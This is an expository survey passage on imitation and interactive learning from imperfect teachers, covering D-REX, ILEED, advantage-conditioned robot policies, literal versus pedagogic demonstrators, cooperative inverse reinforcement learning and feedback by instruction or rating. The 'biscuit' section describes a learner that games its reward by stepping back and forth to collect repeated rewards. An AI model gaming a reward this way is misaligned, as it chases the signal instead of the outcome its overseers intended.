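Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, don't need a human to provide the ranking. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), clones the teacher and then runs the clone with increasing amounts of random noise added to its behaviour. They assume that more noise means worse performance, so they rank the runs by noise level. A feature that becomes more common as the noise increases is probably bad, and one that is equally common at every level probably doesn't matter.

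They also derive a condition that guarantees that a learner will beat its teacher, for reward functions that are weighted sums of features:

J(π∗) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrations D fall short of the best possible return. On the right, ‖ε‖ is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and ε_Φ measures how much the learner's behaviour differs from optimal behaviour. If ε_Φ is negligible, ‖ε‖ is 0.05 and γ is 0.9, the right side is 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1, so the teacher must fall short by more than 1 for the guarantee to hold. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall must be more than 10. The guarantee is easiest to get with a poor teacher, because a nearly perfect one leaves little room for improvement.

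D-REX depends on the assumption that performance falls steadily as noise increases. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a competing method, objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. The Mario program that got stuck against obstacles is a plausible example, since a few random jumps might have freed it. If so, D-REX would have ranked the better attempts below the worse ones. *Imitating the Imperfect* also notes that both methods fix the reward function before the agent starts practising, so it may be wrong in states that the demonstrations never reached.

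### Estimating each teacher's skill

Many datasets record who gave each demonstration but not how good it was. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate skill from the demonstrators' identities and actions alone. Their method, ILEED, models demonstrator i as a blend of the optimal policy and random choice:

π_i(a|s) = ρ · π∗(a|s) + (1 − ρ)/n

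n is the number of available actions, and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in state s, from 0 to 1. This is the third reading of an optimality level. With ρ = 0.8 and ten buttons, it describes the teacher who names the right one 82% of the time. Because ρ can depend on the state, one person can be an expert at washing dishes and another at vacuuming.

The program searches for the policy and expertise levels that make the recorded actions most probable. Suppose Ann and Ben each press button 7 in nine out of ten tries, and Carl presses all ten buttons equally often. Cloning all three equally gives a policy that presses button 7 63% of the time. ILEED can fit the same data with an expertise level ρ of 0.89 for Ann and Ben, 0 for Carl, and an optimal policy that always presses button 7, so the agent does better than any of its teachers.

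However, the data are equally consistent with an optimal policy that presses seven only 90% of the time, which would make Ann and Ben perfect. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the program can rule out such alternatives if it is given the skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills. In practice, the program also has to learn which skills each state requires.

ILEED can also rate demonstrators as skilled because they agree with each other, even when they are wrong. If Ann and Ben shared a habit of pressing button three and Carl correctly pressed seven, the program would probably rate Carl as the poor demonstrator. The model covers only random mistakes, and Beliaev and colleagues list other kinds as future work.

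One test of ILEED used recordings of six people controlling a robot arm that had to put a square nut on a rod. When trained on the 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, ILEED succeeded 73% of the time and a strong version of behavioural cloning, which ignores skill, succeeded 66% of the time. With all 300 demonstrations, both reached 78%. The worse operators' data therefore helped even behavioural cloning, apparently because the benefit of more examples outweighed the harm from their flaws. A designer who discards imperfect demonstrations may lose performance.

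On chess endgames, ILEED sorted players into the right order without seeing their ratings, although it could barely separate the top two of the five groups. In a simulation with three tasks, each of three demonstrators had mastered one task and acted correctly only 10% of the time in the other two. ILEED scored 0.80 and the best demonstrator 0.58. But when all three demonstrators were experts at all three tasks, ILEED scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94, so estimating skill can slightly lower the score when demonstrators are equally skilled.

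### Training on everything and asking for the best

A conditioned policy takes the optimality level as an extra input, written π(a|s, level), which lets it learn from bad behaviour that weighting methods largely ignore. During training, the input is the level each recorded step achieved. Afterwards, the user sets it high, and the policy produces the kind of action that had high levels in the training data. This works like a goal-conditioned policy, except that the input describes quality instead of a goal.

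One choice of level is the return, the total reward of the whole trajectory, but a high return can come from luck. In the owner's kitchen, carrying two glasses at once usually earns 2 but averages only 1 because of breakages. Suppose carrying them one at a time always earns 1.5. Every trajectory with a return of 2 involves carrying two at once, so a robot asked for a return of 2 will do that, even though it earns less on average.

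The *advantage* corrects for this. Zhang and colleagues define it as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q is the expected return after taking action a, and V is the expected return in that state under the current policy. If the robot has used both methods equally often, V is 1.25. Carrying two glasses has an advantage of −0.25 and carrying one has +0.25. The comparison is with the average action, so a positive advantage doesn't mean that an action is close to the best.

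Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used advantage labels to train π∗0.6, a large robot model of the same kind as the one in *DexHiL*. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. The robot attempts a task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs a large amount.
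3. The program estimates the advantage of each action and labels it "positive" if the advantage is above a threshold and "negative" if it isn't.
4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra text input. When the robot works, the input is always "positive".

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The prediction fell by 70 over 50 steps, so the advantage is 70 − 50 = +20. If the robot had fumbled and the prediction had fallen only to 390, the advantage would have been 10 − 50 = −40.

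The label is relative because it depends on the threshold. When specialising the model for a task, Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already did successfully but slowly, they reduced this share to about 10%. In the first stage of training, on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, only about 30% of the data counted as positive, so most of it had a negative label. Under Metz and colleagues' simplest assumption, all of it would have been labelled 1.

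The user can also exaggerate the difference between good and typical behaviour. During training, the program leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns how common each action is overall. It can then choose actions in proportion to

π(a) · (π(a|positive)/π(a))ᵏ

Suppose two actions are equally common overall, but 70% of positive examples use the first. The robot then chooses the first action 70% of the time with k = 1 and 84% of the time with k = 2. Amin and colleagues mostly used k = 1 because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

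After training on its own attempts, the robot completed more than twice as many espresso drinks and runs of its most varied laundry task per hour, and its failure rate roughly halved. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break. For T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. In a stricter test, folding a shirt with the collar facing up, it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections.

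Amin and colleagues also compared conditioning with advantage-weighted regression, which gives better actions more weight, much as confidence weighting does. The weighted policy, trained on the same data, had a reasonable success rate but was much slower than the conditioned one. This suggests that it is better to keep the bad examples and label them, at least for this model and the laundry task tested. But the company was testing its own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

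### Who supplies the levels?

People could give π∗0.6's success labels without scoring individual movements, because the value function did that. But its scores can only reflect what the success labels capture. If a fast way of putting glasses away scratches them and the raters don't notice, the fast movements will get positive labels.

In many other experiments, nobody judged the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues ranked their simulated robots' demonstrations by true reward, although T-REX is supposed to make that reward unnecessary. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores to use in Wu and colleagues' methods, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward instead. That reward is an optimality level in the first sense, but the formula requires something closer to the second. Suppose three demonstrators contribute equally and have normalised rewards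 of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. The best one gets only 48% of the total weight. If their behaviour never overlapped, the correct scores would be 1, 0 and 0, and the best would get all the weight. The paper used Wu and colleagues' methods as baselines for its own, so this substitution may have made the comparison unfair to them.

Other researchers try to reduce the work of scoring. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (2022) collects scores in a related environment where they are easier to get, trains a predictor on them, and adapts it to the new environment. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) adjusts the scores until imitating the demonstrations, weighted by score, produces a good policy. This avoids scoring each step by hand, but it still requires a way to measure how good the policy is.

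A program can also base its confidence scores on the policy it has just learned, giving more weight to actions that the policy already favours. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns that the scores can then drift towards bad demonstrations if these are the majority. If 70% of the demonstrations put the glass on the table, the first clone does so 70% of the time. Weighting the data by the clone's own probabilities raises this to 84%, and a second round raises it to 93%, although the robot has learned nothing new about where the glass belongs.

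Amin and colleagues overrode the calculated labels for human corrections and marked every one as positive. They call this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they also say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The rule changes a label only when the value function would have led to a negative one, either because the correction was clumsy or because the value function was trained on too few similar situations to rate it accurately. If a person rescues an attempt that was about to fail, the predicted outcome improves sharply and the correction would probably have been labeled positive anyway. Amin and colleagues found the rule useful with expert operators, but it would be riskier with people like the eight in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, whose corrections were worse than full demonstrations.

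## Should an agent treat an instruction as a deliberate act of teaching?

In the three-route example, the robot assumed that its owner picked a route as she would have if nobody had been watching. But a person giving a demonstration knows the robot is watching and may pick the route that makes her point most clearly.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person who can reach her destination equally well either way. If grass is allowed, she walks on it half the time when she is simply going somewhere, but always when she wants to show the robot that it is allowed. They call a person who simply pursues the task *literal* and one who acts to inform the robot *pedagogic*.

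Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 33%. If it assumes she is pedagogic, the probability falls to zero, because she would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. A robot that assumes it is being taught is often called *pragmatic*.

### Showing and doing

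Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really demonstrate differently when they are teaching. Their model of a teacher starts from an onlooker who assumes that she is literal. If the onlooker would give the true reward function R a probability of P(R | j) after seeing trajectory j, the teacher chooses j with a probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α

where α is how hard she tries to be clear. If grass is allowed, the onlooker would give this a probability of 1 after seeing her on the grass and 1/3 after seeing her on the pavement. With α = 1, she walks on the grass 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75% of the time, and with α = 2, 90% of the time.

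In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. A person can reach a goal in the upper right by going right and then up, but the first part of that path looks like a trip to the goal in the lower right, so going up first is clearer. People showing a partner their moves took the clearer path in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people just doing the task.

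The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty. People doing the task took efficient routes. People showing it visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped back over them, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing the task. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, still learned the rewards better from the people showing it.

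Looping over safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups earned about the same, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward people would give up to be clear. Ho, Cushman and colleagues also argue that a demonstration communicates through pauses, repetition and exaggeration only if the actor and the observer both understand that the actor means to convey something. An observer who doesn't understand this may think that a person walking in circles on orange tiles is lost.

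### When an expert should act less like an expert

Giving up some reward to teach can be the right choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so a designer doesn't have to specify either as a goal.

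In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. While the robot watches, she makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

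Making one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51 whatever θ is, while making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). She should therefore make one of each when θ is between about 0.45 (41/92) and, by symmetry, about 0.55. An expert acting alone would choose this only when θ is exactly 0.5. So even when a robot expects its teacher to act like an expert, doing so may not be the best way to teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. In one case, an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teacher also visited another good spot, so the robot learned about both. Across the simulations, robots lost less reward after learning from the teacher than from the expert. They were easiest to teach when they expected a slightly imperfect demonstrator. A robot that expects perfection predicts the same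 path for many reward functions, so the teacher's path can't show it which one is hers.

A person can teach an agent even by doing nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a cooking game in which the human waits instead of picking an ingredient, because picking any ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

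### What if she isn't teaching?

If people have good reason to teach, it seems natural for a robot to assume that they are teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the riskier assumption. Let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the robot that responds best to her. H₁ is a pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the pragmatic robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

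U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Each inequality follows from one of the definitions. R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. A robot that wrongly assumes it is being taught therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes it isn't.

But a literal robot can be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot adding to a stack of two blocks to build one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block and the robot places the last one.

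Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20%, but she wants A and puts her block at the side. A literal robot expects someone who wants B to do the same half the time, so it raises the probability of A only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It then puts its block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had started on top, so she can't get A whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below one third.

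A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have started on top, since that can't be mistaken for A. It takes a block at the side to mean A and completes that shape. But if she wants B and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, the pragmatic robot gets it wrong. If people want A 20% of the time, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| | She signals deliberately | She simply builds |
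|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

In this example, the pragmatic robot is the better choice only if more than half of people signal deliberately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. Here it does let the person get either shape, but she has to know what the robot will infer from her first block. Their proofs assume perfectly rational people, and they didn't test the method with real people.

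Milli and Dragan did use human data, from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. As their theory predicts, a pragmatic robot learning from people who were only doing the task was less accurate than a literal robot learning from people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot was also slightly less accurate than the literal one when both learned from people who were teaching, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot's model of teachers used settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match these same participants, so it should have had an advantage.

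One reason may be that people who try to teach don't always behave like the model's teachers. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so the real participants must have differed from the model in other ways too.

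A model that mixes teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's moves much better than a model of either alone, but it didn't improve the robot's inferences about the rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that one model of people can predict their behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring what they want. For example, a model might gain accuracy by predicting how often people double back out of habit, while getting worse at predicting the few moves that distinguish one reward function from another.

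This risk largely disappears when the teacher is a program, because the designer knows how it teaches. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trains both a teacher and a pragmatic learner. Both practise inferring goals from their own trajectories, and the teacher also makes its demonstrations less ambiguous.

### Advice for mushroom pickers

When people teach in words, the kind of sentence they choose can show how widely they mean it to apply. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, where a guide advises tourists picking mushrooms.

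Each mushroom's value is the sum of a number for its colour and one for its texture. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. Each patch contains three of the nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The tourist picks one mushroom per patch. The guide knows the values but sees only the first patch and can say only one thing. An instruction names a mushroom to take, and a description gives the value of one feature.

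A *literal listener* takes the speaker's words at face value. After an instruction, it chooses the named mushroom whenever that mushroom is available and otherwise chooses at random. After a description, it knows the value of one feature but nothing about the others, and it usually chooses the mushroom with the highest expected value.

The guide chooses her words to maximise the listener's average reward over H patches. H is the *horizon*, which measures how long the listener will have to rely on her advice:

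U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the expected reward in the patch she can see, and U_future is the average over all 84 patches. U_future gets no weight when H = 1 and three quarters of the weight when H = 4.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a spotted blue one worth −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the listener always takes the mushroom it expects to be best and breaks ties at random.

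"Take the spotted red one" earns 1 here. A third of all patches contain a spotted red mushroom. In the others, the listener picks at random from the remaining eight kinds, which are worth −1/8 on average. U_future is therefore 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/8 = 0.25.

"Green is +2" doesn't help the listener in the first patch, where a random pick earns an average of 0. But 64 of the 84 patches contain a green mushroom, and the listener earns an average of 2 in those. It earns an average of −1 in the other 20, so U_future is (64 × 2 − 20)/84 = 1.29.

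| What the guide says | U_present | U_future | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "Green is +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.16 |

The instruction is best for a trip to one patch, the warning about blue for a trip to two, and the fact about green for longer trips, even though nothing green is in sight.

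Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated guides in all 84 starting patches, with horizons from 1 to 10. At H = 1, guides who could only give instructions achieved the highest possible average, 1.75, because they could always name the best mushroom in view. Guides who could only give descriptions did almost as well at H = 1 and much better at long horizons. The scores were close at H = 1 because the patches were small, and one feature often identifies the best of three mushrooms. In larger patches, instructions had a bigger advantage at short horizons.

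### Working out how far advice extends

A *pragmatic listener* infers what values would have led the guide to give her instruction. If she says to take the spotted red mushroom in the example patch, the listener can infer that spotted is probably worth more than solid, since otherwise she would have named the solid red one. Red is probably worth more than blue, because she passed over the spotted blue one. These inferences give the listener some idea what to pick if the next patch has no spotted red mushroom, where a literal listener would have to guess.

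How much it should infer depends on H, which the listener may not know. Sumers and colleagues' solution is to infer the horizon and the reward values together:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here w is a set of feature values, s is the patch, u is what the guide said, and the sum runs over the possible horizons. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about the present patch, so the listener generalises cautiously, whereas a description suggests that she had later patches in mind.

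To test this, they recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, who were visiting one, two or four patches, for a total of 2,772 pieces of advice. The guides got no feedback on how the tourists did. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others, and more than nine in ten guides used both.

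Sumers and colleagues then gave this advice to several simulated listeners and measured the average reward each would earn across all 84 patches. Picking at random would earn 0, and a perfect listener would earn 1.75. In a separate test, the listeners combined the advice with trial and error over 25 picks. Regret is the total reward they lost by not always picking the best mushroom.

| Listener | Average reward from advice alone | Regret after 25 picks |
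|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more from the advice than the one that knew it, and the difference was statistically significant. This is probably because people's choice of words for a given horizon didn't exactly match the theory.

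Inferring the horizon helped only with instructions. Compared with a literal reading, it raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. It did worse on descriptions because people almost always told the truth, whereas the model is built on the assumption that guides exaggerate when this would help the tourist. After hearing "spotted is +1", the listener therefore still assigns a fairly high probability to +2. A listener that read instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97.

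In the test with trial and error, taking instructions literally had another drawback. In 57% of the instructions, the guide named a mushroom that wasn't the best of the nine, usually because the best one wasn't in the patch. The literal listener kept taking the named mushroom whenever it appeared, even after learning from experience that another one in the patch was probably worth more. The pragmatic listeners treated the instruction as evidence that later experience could outweigh.

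### Does this answer the objection?

Sumers and colleagues accept Milli and Dragan's warning about wrong assumptions and propose inferring the horizon to reduce the risk, which worked better than either fixed assumption in their experiment. But the two papers use "literal" differently. The literal listener in the mushroom task obeys an instruction and learns nothing about the rewards from it, while Milli and Dragan's literal robot infers rewards from everything a person does. Among the mushroom listeners, the pragmatic one that assumes H = 1 is closest to that robot, because it treats an instruction only as a choice between the mushrooms in view.

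That cautious listener did worse than the one that assumed H = 4, so reading too little into the advice hurt performance more than reading too much. However, about two thirds of the advice was for tourists visiting more than one patch, which favoured the broader assumption. With more single-patch tourists, the cautious listener might have outperformed the other.

The researchers also asked every guide in the experiment to choose the most helpful thing to say, so all of them were trying to help. The horizon describes how far they meant their help to extend. A robot can't use it to work out whether a person walking across a lawn is teaching it anything, and Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot failed because of that uncertainty. Inferring the scope of advice therefore seems worthwhile when the robot already knows that it is advice. When the robot is watching someone go about her day, the literal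 reading still seems safer, though an owner can often make it clear that she is teaching by saying "watch this".

An agent can also ask what someone means. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave language models building instructions from two simulated speakers, who each left out a colour or a number in 12 of their 20 instructions. The natural guess was to match the last thing built. This was always right for one speaker but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for the other.

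A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. The natural guess therefore earned 10 points with the reliable speaker, while asking first earned only 5. With the unreliable speaker, guessing lost 3.3 points on average and asking still earned 5. The best strategy was to ask only the unreliable speaker.

None of the three models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the reliable speaker 11.75 questions and the unreliable one 12, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked them 8.5 and 9.5. Yet in a separate test without questions, where the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 and Gemini reported clearly lower confidence about the unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions. These two models distinguished between the speakers but didn't use that distinction to decide when to ask.

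## Are people better at instructing or at rating?

An agent depends on the feedback its teachers are able and willing to give, however well it interprets that feedback. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared instructing and rating directly by having 20 university students teach a program to drive a simulated car.

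The car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up. The car has to rock back and forth to gain speed, so the best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction it is already moving. At each step, the program can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast.

None of the students had experience with machine learning, and the researchers explained the solution to all of them beforehand. Ten students gave instructions, pressing one key for "left" and another for "right", and the car obeyed on its next step. The other ten gave ratings, pressing one key to approve of the car's last action, which added 1 to its reward, and another to disapprove, which subtracted 1. Everyone had about half a second per step and could press nothing. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or got tired of teaching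 it.

The instructions were correct almost twice as often as the ratings when checked against the best policy. The instructors also gave feedback on more than twice as many steps and took almost twice as large a share of their opportunities to give it.

The difference in accuracy was far too large to be chance, but the evidence for the other two differences is weaker. For the share of opportunities, the p-value was 0.11, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. Bignold and colleagues set their limit at 11.46%, which is also the exact p-value of the weakest result they called significant. The difference in the number of steps meets the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.037, and they take it as a sign that people are willing to instruct for longer than they are willing to rate. Yet the two groups of students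 gave similar answers when asked about the time they had spent, and most people in both were content with it.

### Ratings that arrive late

The ratings may have been less accurate mainly because of the time limit. Suppose the car chooses at random among its three actions, one of which is correct. A student who judges perfectly will approve a third of the time. But if each rating arrives one step late, the program applies it to the next action instead. The rating will then be correct only if she approved and the next action was also correct (1/3 × 1/3), or if she disapproved and the next action was also wrong (2/3 × 2/3), which adds up to 5/9, or 56%. An instruction to go right is usually still correct when it arrives late, because the car needs the same instruction until it turns round.

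The pattern of errors fits this explanation, which Bignold and colleagues also favour. Wrong instructions were most common in the states where the best action changes, while wrong ratings had no obvious pattern. Rating may also have taken more thought. An instructor could follow a simple rule based on the car's direction, but a rater also had to notice which action the program had chosen.

A better design could remove some of this disadvantage. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues point out in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) that TAMER allows for a delay between an action and its rating. The agent can also pause. In Cederborg, Grover and colleagues' *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), 26 people rated recorded games of Pac-Man in which Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each action. A learning program then played 1,000 games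 using their ratings. On the harder of two boards, it averaged 413 points, compared with 354 without a teacher and 372 with ratings from a simulated teacher. The simulated teacher gave good ratings to only one way of winning, while people recognised several good strategies.

### Being obeyed

People also seem to find instructing more pleasant than rating. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) describes an experiment in which 24 people trained two agents by voice in a simple game. Each agent had to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding radiation. Participants gave one agent advice, such as "go right", and the other critique, such as "good job" or "you're wasting time". A program sorted the critique into positive and negative.

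Participants found the agent that took advice more intelligent and less frustrating. One felt "powerless to direct future actions" when giving critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another didn't understand how the agent would use the critique.

However, the agents differed in how they used feedback as well as in the kind they took. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) explains that she designed the advice agent to behave as people expect. It followed advice at once, kept following it for a while, and repeated the advised action whenever it returned to the same state. The other agent weighed the critique against its own estimates, so it could repeat an action the person had just criticised.

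In a second experiment, another 24 people trained four agents that all took spoken advice and used the same basic learning algorithm. One agent followed each piece of advice for five steps, one for a single step, one only with a certain probability, and one after a delay of two seconds. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating, and the delayed agent the most frustrating and the least intelligent.

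Instructing can also be frustrating if the agent is slow or unreliable. An agent that learns from ratings can never respond as directly as one that takes instructions, because a rating doesn't specify its next action. Some of the frustration with ratings may therefore be unavoidable, but Feigh and Krening leave to future work which features of critique people dislike.

The same point applies to Bignold and colleagues' trial. The instructors gave their car a higher score for following advice than the raters gave theirs, but the instructed car was programmed to obey every instruction.

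### Some ratings are harder than others

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of feedback with 144 online participants. Half of them worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with captions for photos. Each person answered five questions of each kind:

- Showing: fly the lander, or type a caption.
- Thumbs: give one flight or caption a thumbs up or down.
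- Comparing: choose the better of two flights or captions.
- Highlighting: mark the best part of a flight, or the parts of a photo that best justify its caption.

Koppol and colleagues call only the last kind "evaluating", although thumbs and comparisons are also evaluative feedback in the usual sense. They measured workload by asking people how much mental effort each kind took and by timing how quickly they pressed a key when a circle on the screen turned pink, since people tend to react more slowly when they are concentrating on something else.

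| | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | longest for highlighting, then comparing | longest for highlighting |
| Reported effort | highest for highlighting | highest for highlighting |
| Reaction to the circle | slower when showing than with thumbs | fastest when highlighting |
| Confidence in each answer | higher for showing and thumbs than for the other two | highest for showing, then thumbs |
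| Order of preference | showing, comparing, thumbs, highlighting | thumbs, comparing, showing, highlighting |

People found it easy to demonstrate a flight, although Koppol and colleagues had expected feedback to be harder to give when there are more possible responses. A thumbs up or down has only two possible responses, while a flight of 100 steps with four controls has 4¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁶⁰. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people take mental shortcuts instead of thinking through every possible flight.

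People took longer to compare two flights than to fly the lander, presumably because they had to watch two videos. This counts against the common view that comparisons take less effort.

The two measures of workload give different results in places. People said highlighting was the hardest, but in the caption task they reacted to the circle fastest while highlighting. They also spent longer on it, which may have given them more time to attend to the circle. Koppol and colleagues report how confident people were in their answers but not how good the answers were, so a participant who crashed the lander could still have reported high confidence.

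### What a biscuit means

Even an accurate and prompt rating can be misunderstood. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk up the path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step towards the door. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he learns to go into the house. But if he only wants biscuits, he can earn more by repeatedly stepping back and then forward again.

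Suppose the door is three steps away, steps back earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 biscuits to him. Stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, which comes to 5.26. The owner could fix this by giving a biscuit only when he reaches the house, or by punishing steps back severely enough.

If people thought of rewards as something the learner tries to accumulate, they would avoid creating such loops. Ho and colleagues tested this in three sets of experiments with virtual dogs, some of which followed a fixed script while others learned from the feedback. Participants were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to signal which actions were right. People who receive rewards and punishments seem to interpret them this way too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of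 Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something.

An agent that adds ratings to its reward is therefore likely to misunderstand its teacher. The rated car in Bignold and colleagues' trial was such an agent. It lost 1 for every step it took to reach the top and gained 1 for each approval, so the net reward for an approved step was zero. If its teacher had approved of every step, the car would have had no incentive to reach the top quickly.

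Policy shaping, the method that Cederborg and colleagues tested, treats ratings as evidence about which action is right. Write C for the probability that a rating is correct and Δ for the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals. The probability that the action is good is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, one approval gives a probability of 70%, two give 84% and three give 93%. Extra approvals make the agent more certain, but it doesn't try to accumulate them, so Fido would gain nothing by stepping back.

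This method still assumes the teacher is judging the action the agent has just taken. According to Cederborg and colleagues, people also use ratings to motivate a learner and to judge what they expect it to do next. If the dishwasher robot hesitates in front of the wrong cupboard and its owner says "good, keep going" to encourage it, the robot will become more confident that the cupboard is the right one. Cederborg and colleagues cite work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a separate button for encouragement reduced this problem.

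### What silence means

Teachers in Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man study gave no rating 30% of the time, so the researchers tested different ways of interpreting silence. The agent learned better when it took silence as approval, even when the researchers had told the teachers that it would take silence to mean it could have done better.

Part of the reason is that the recorded moves were better than random ones. Approving of every move worked better than disapproving of every move, so the result may not hold for an agent that mostly behaves badly.

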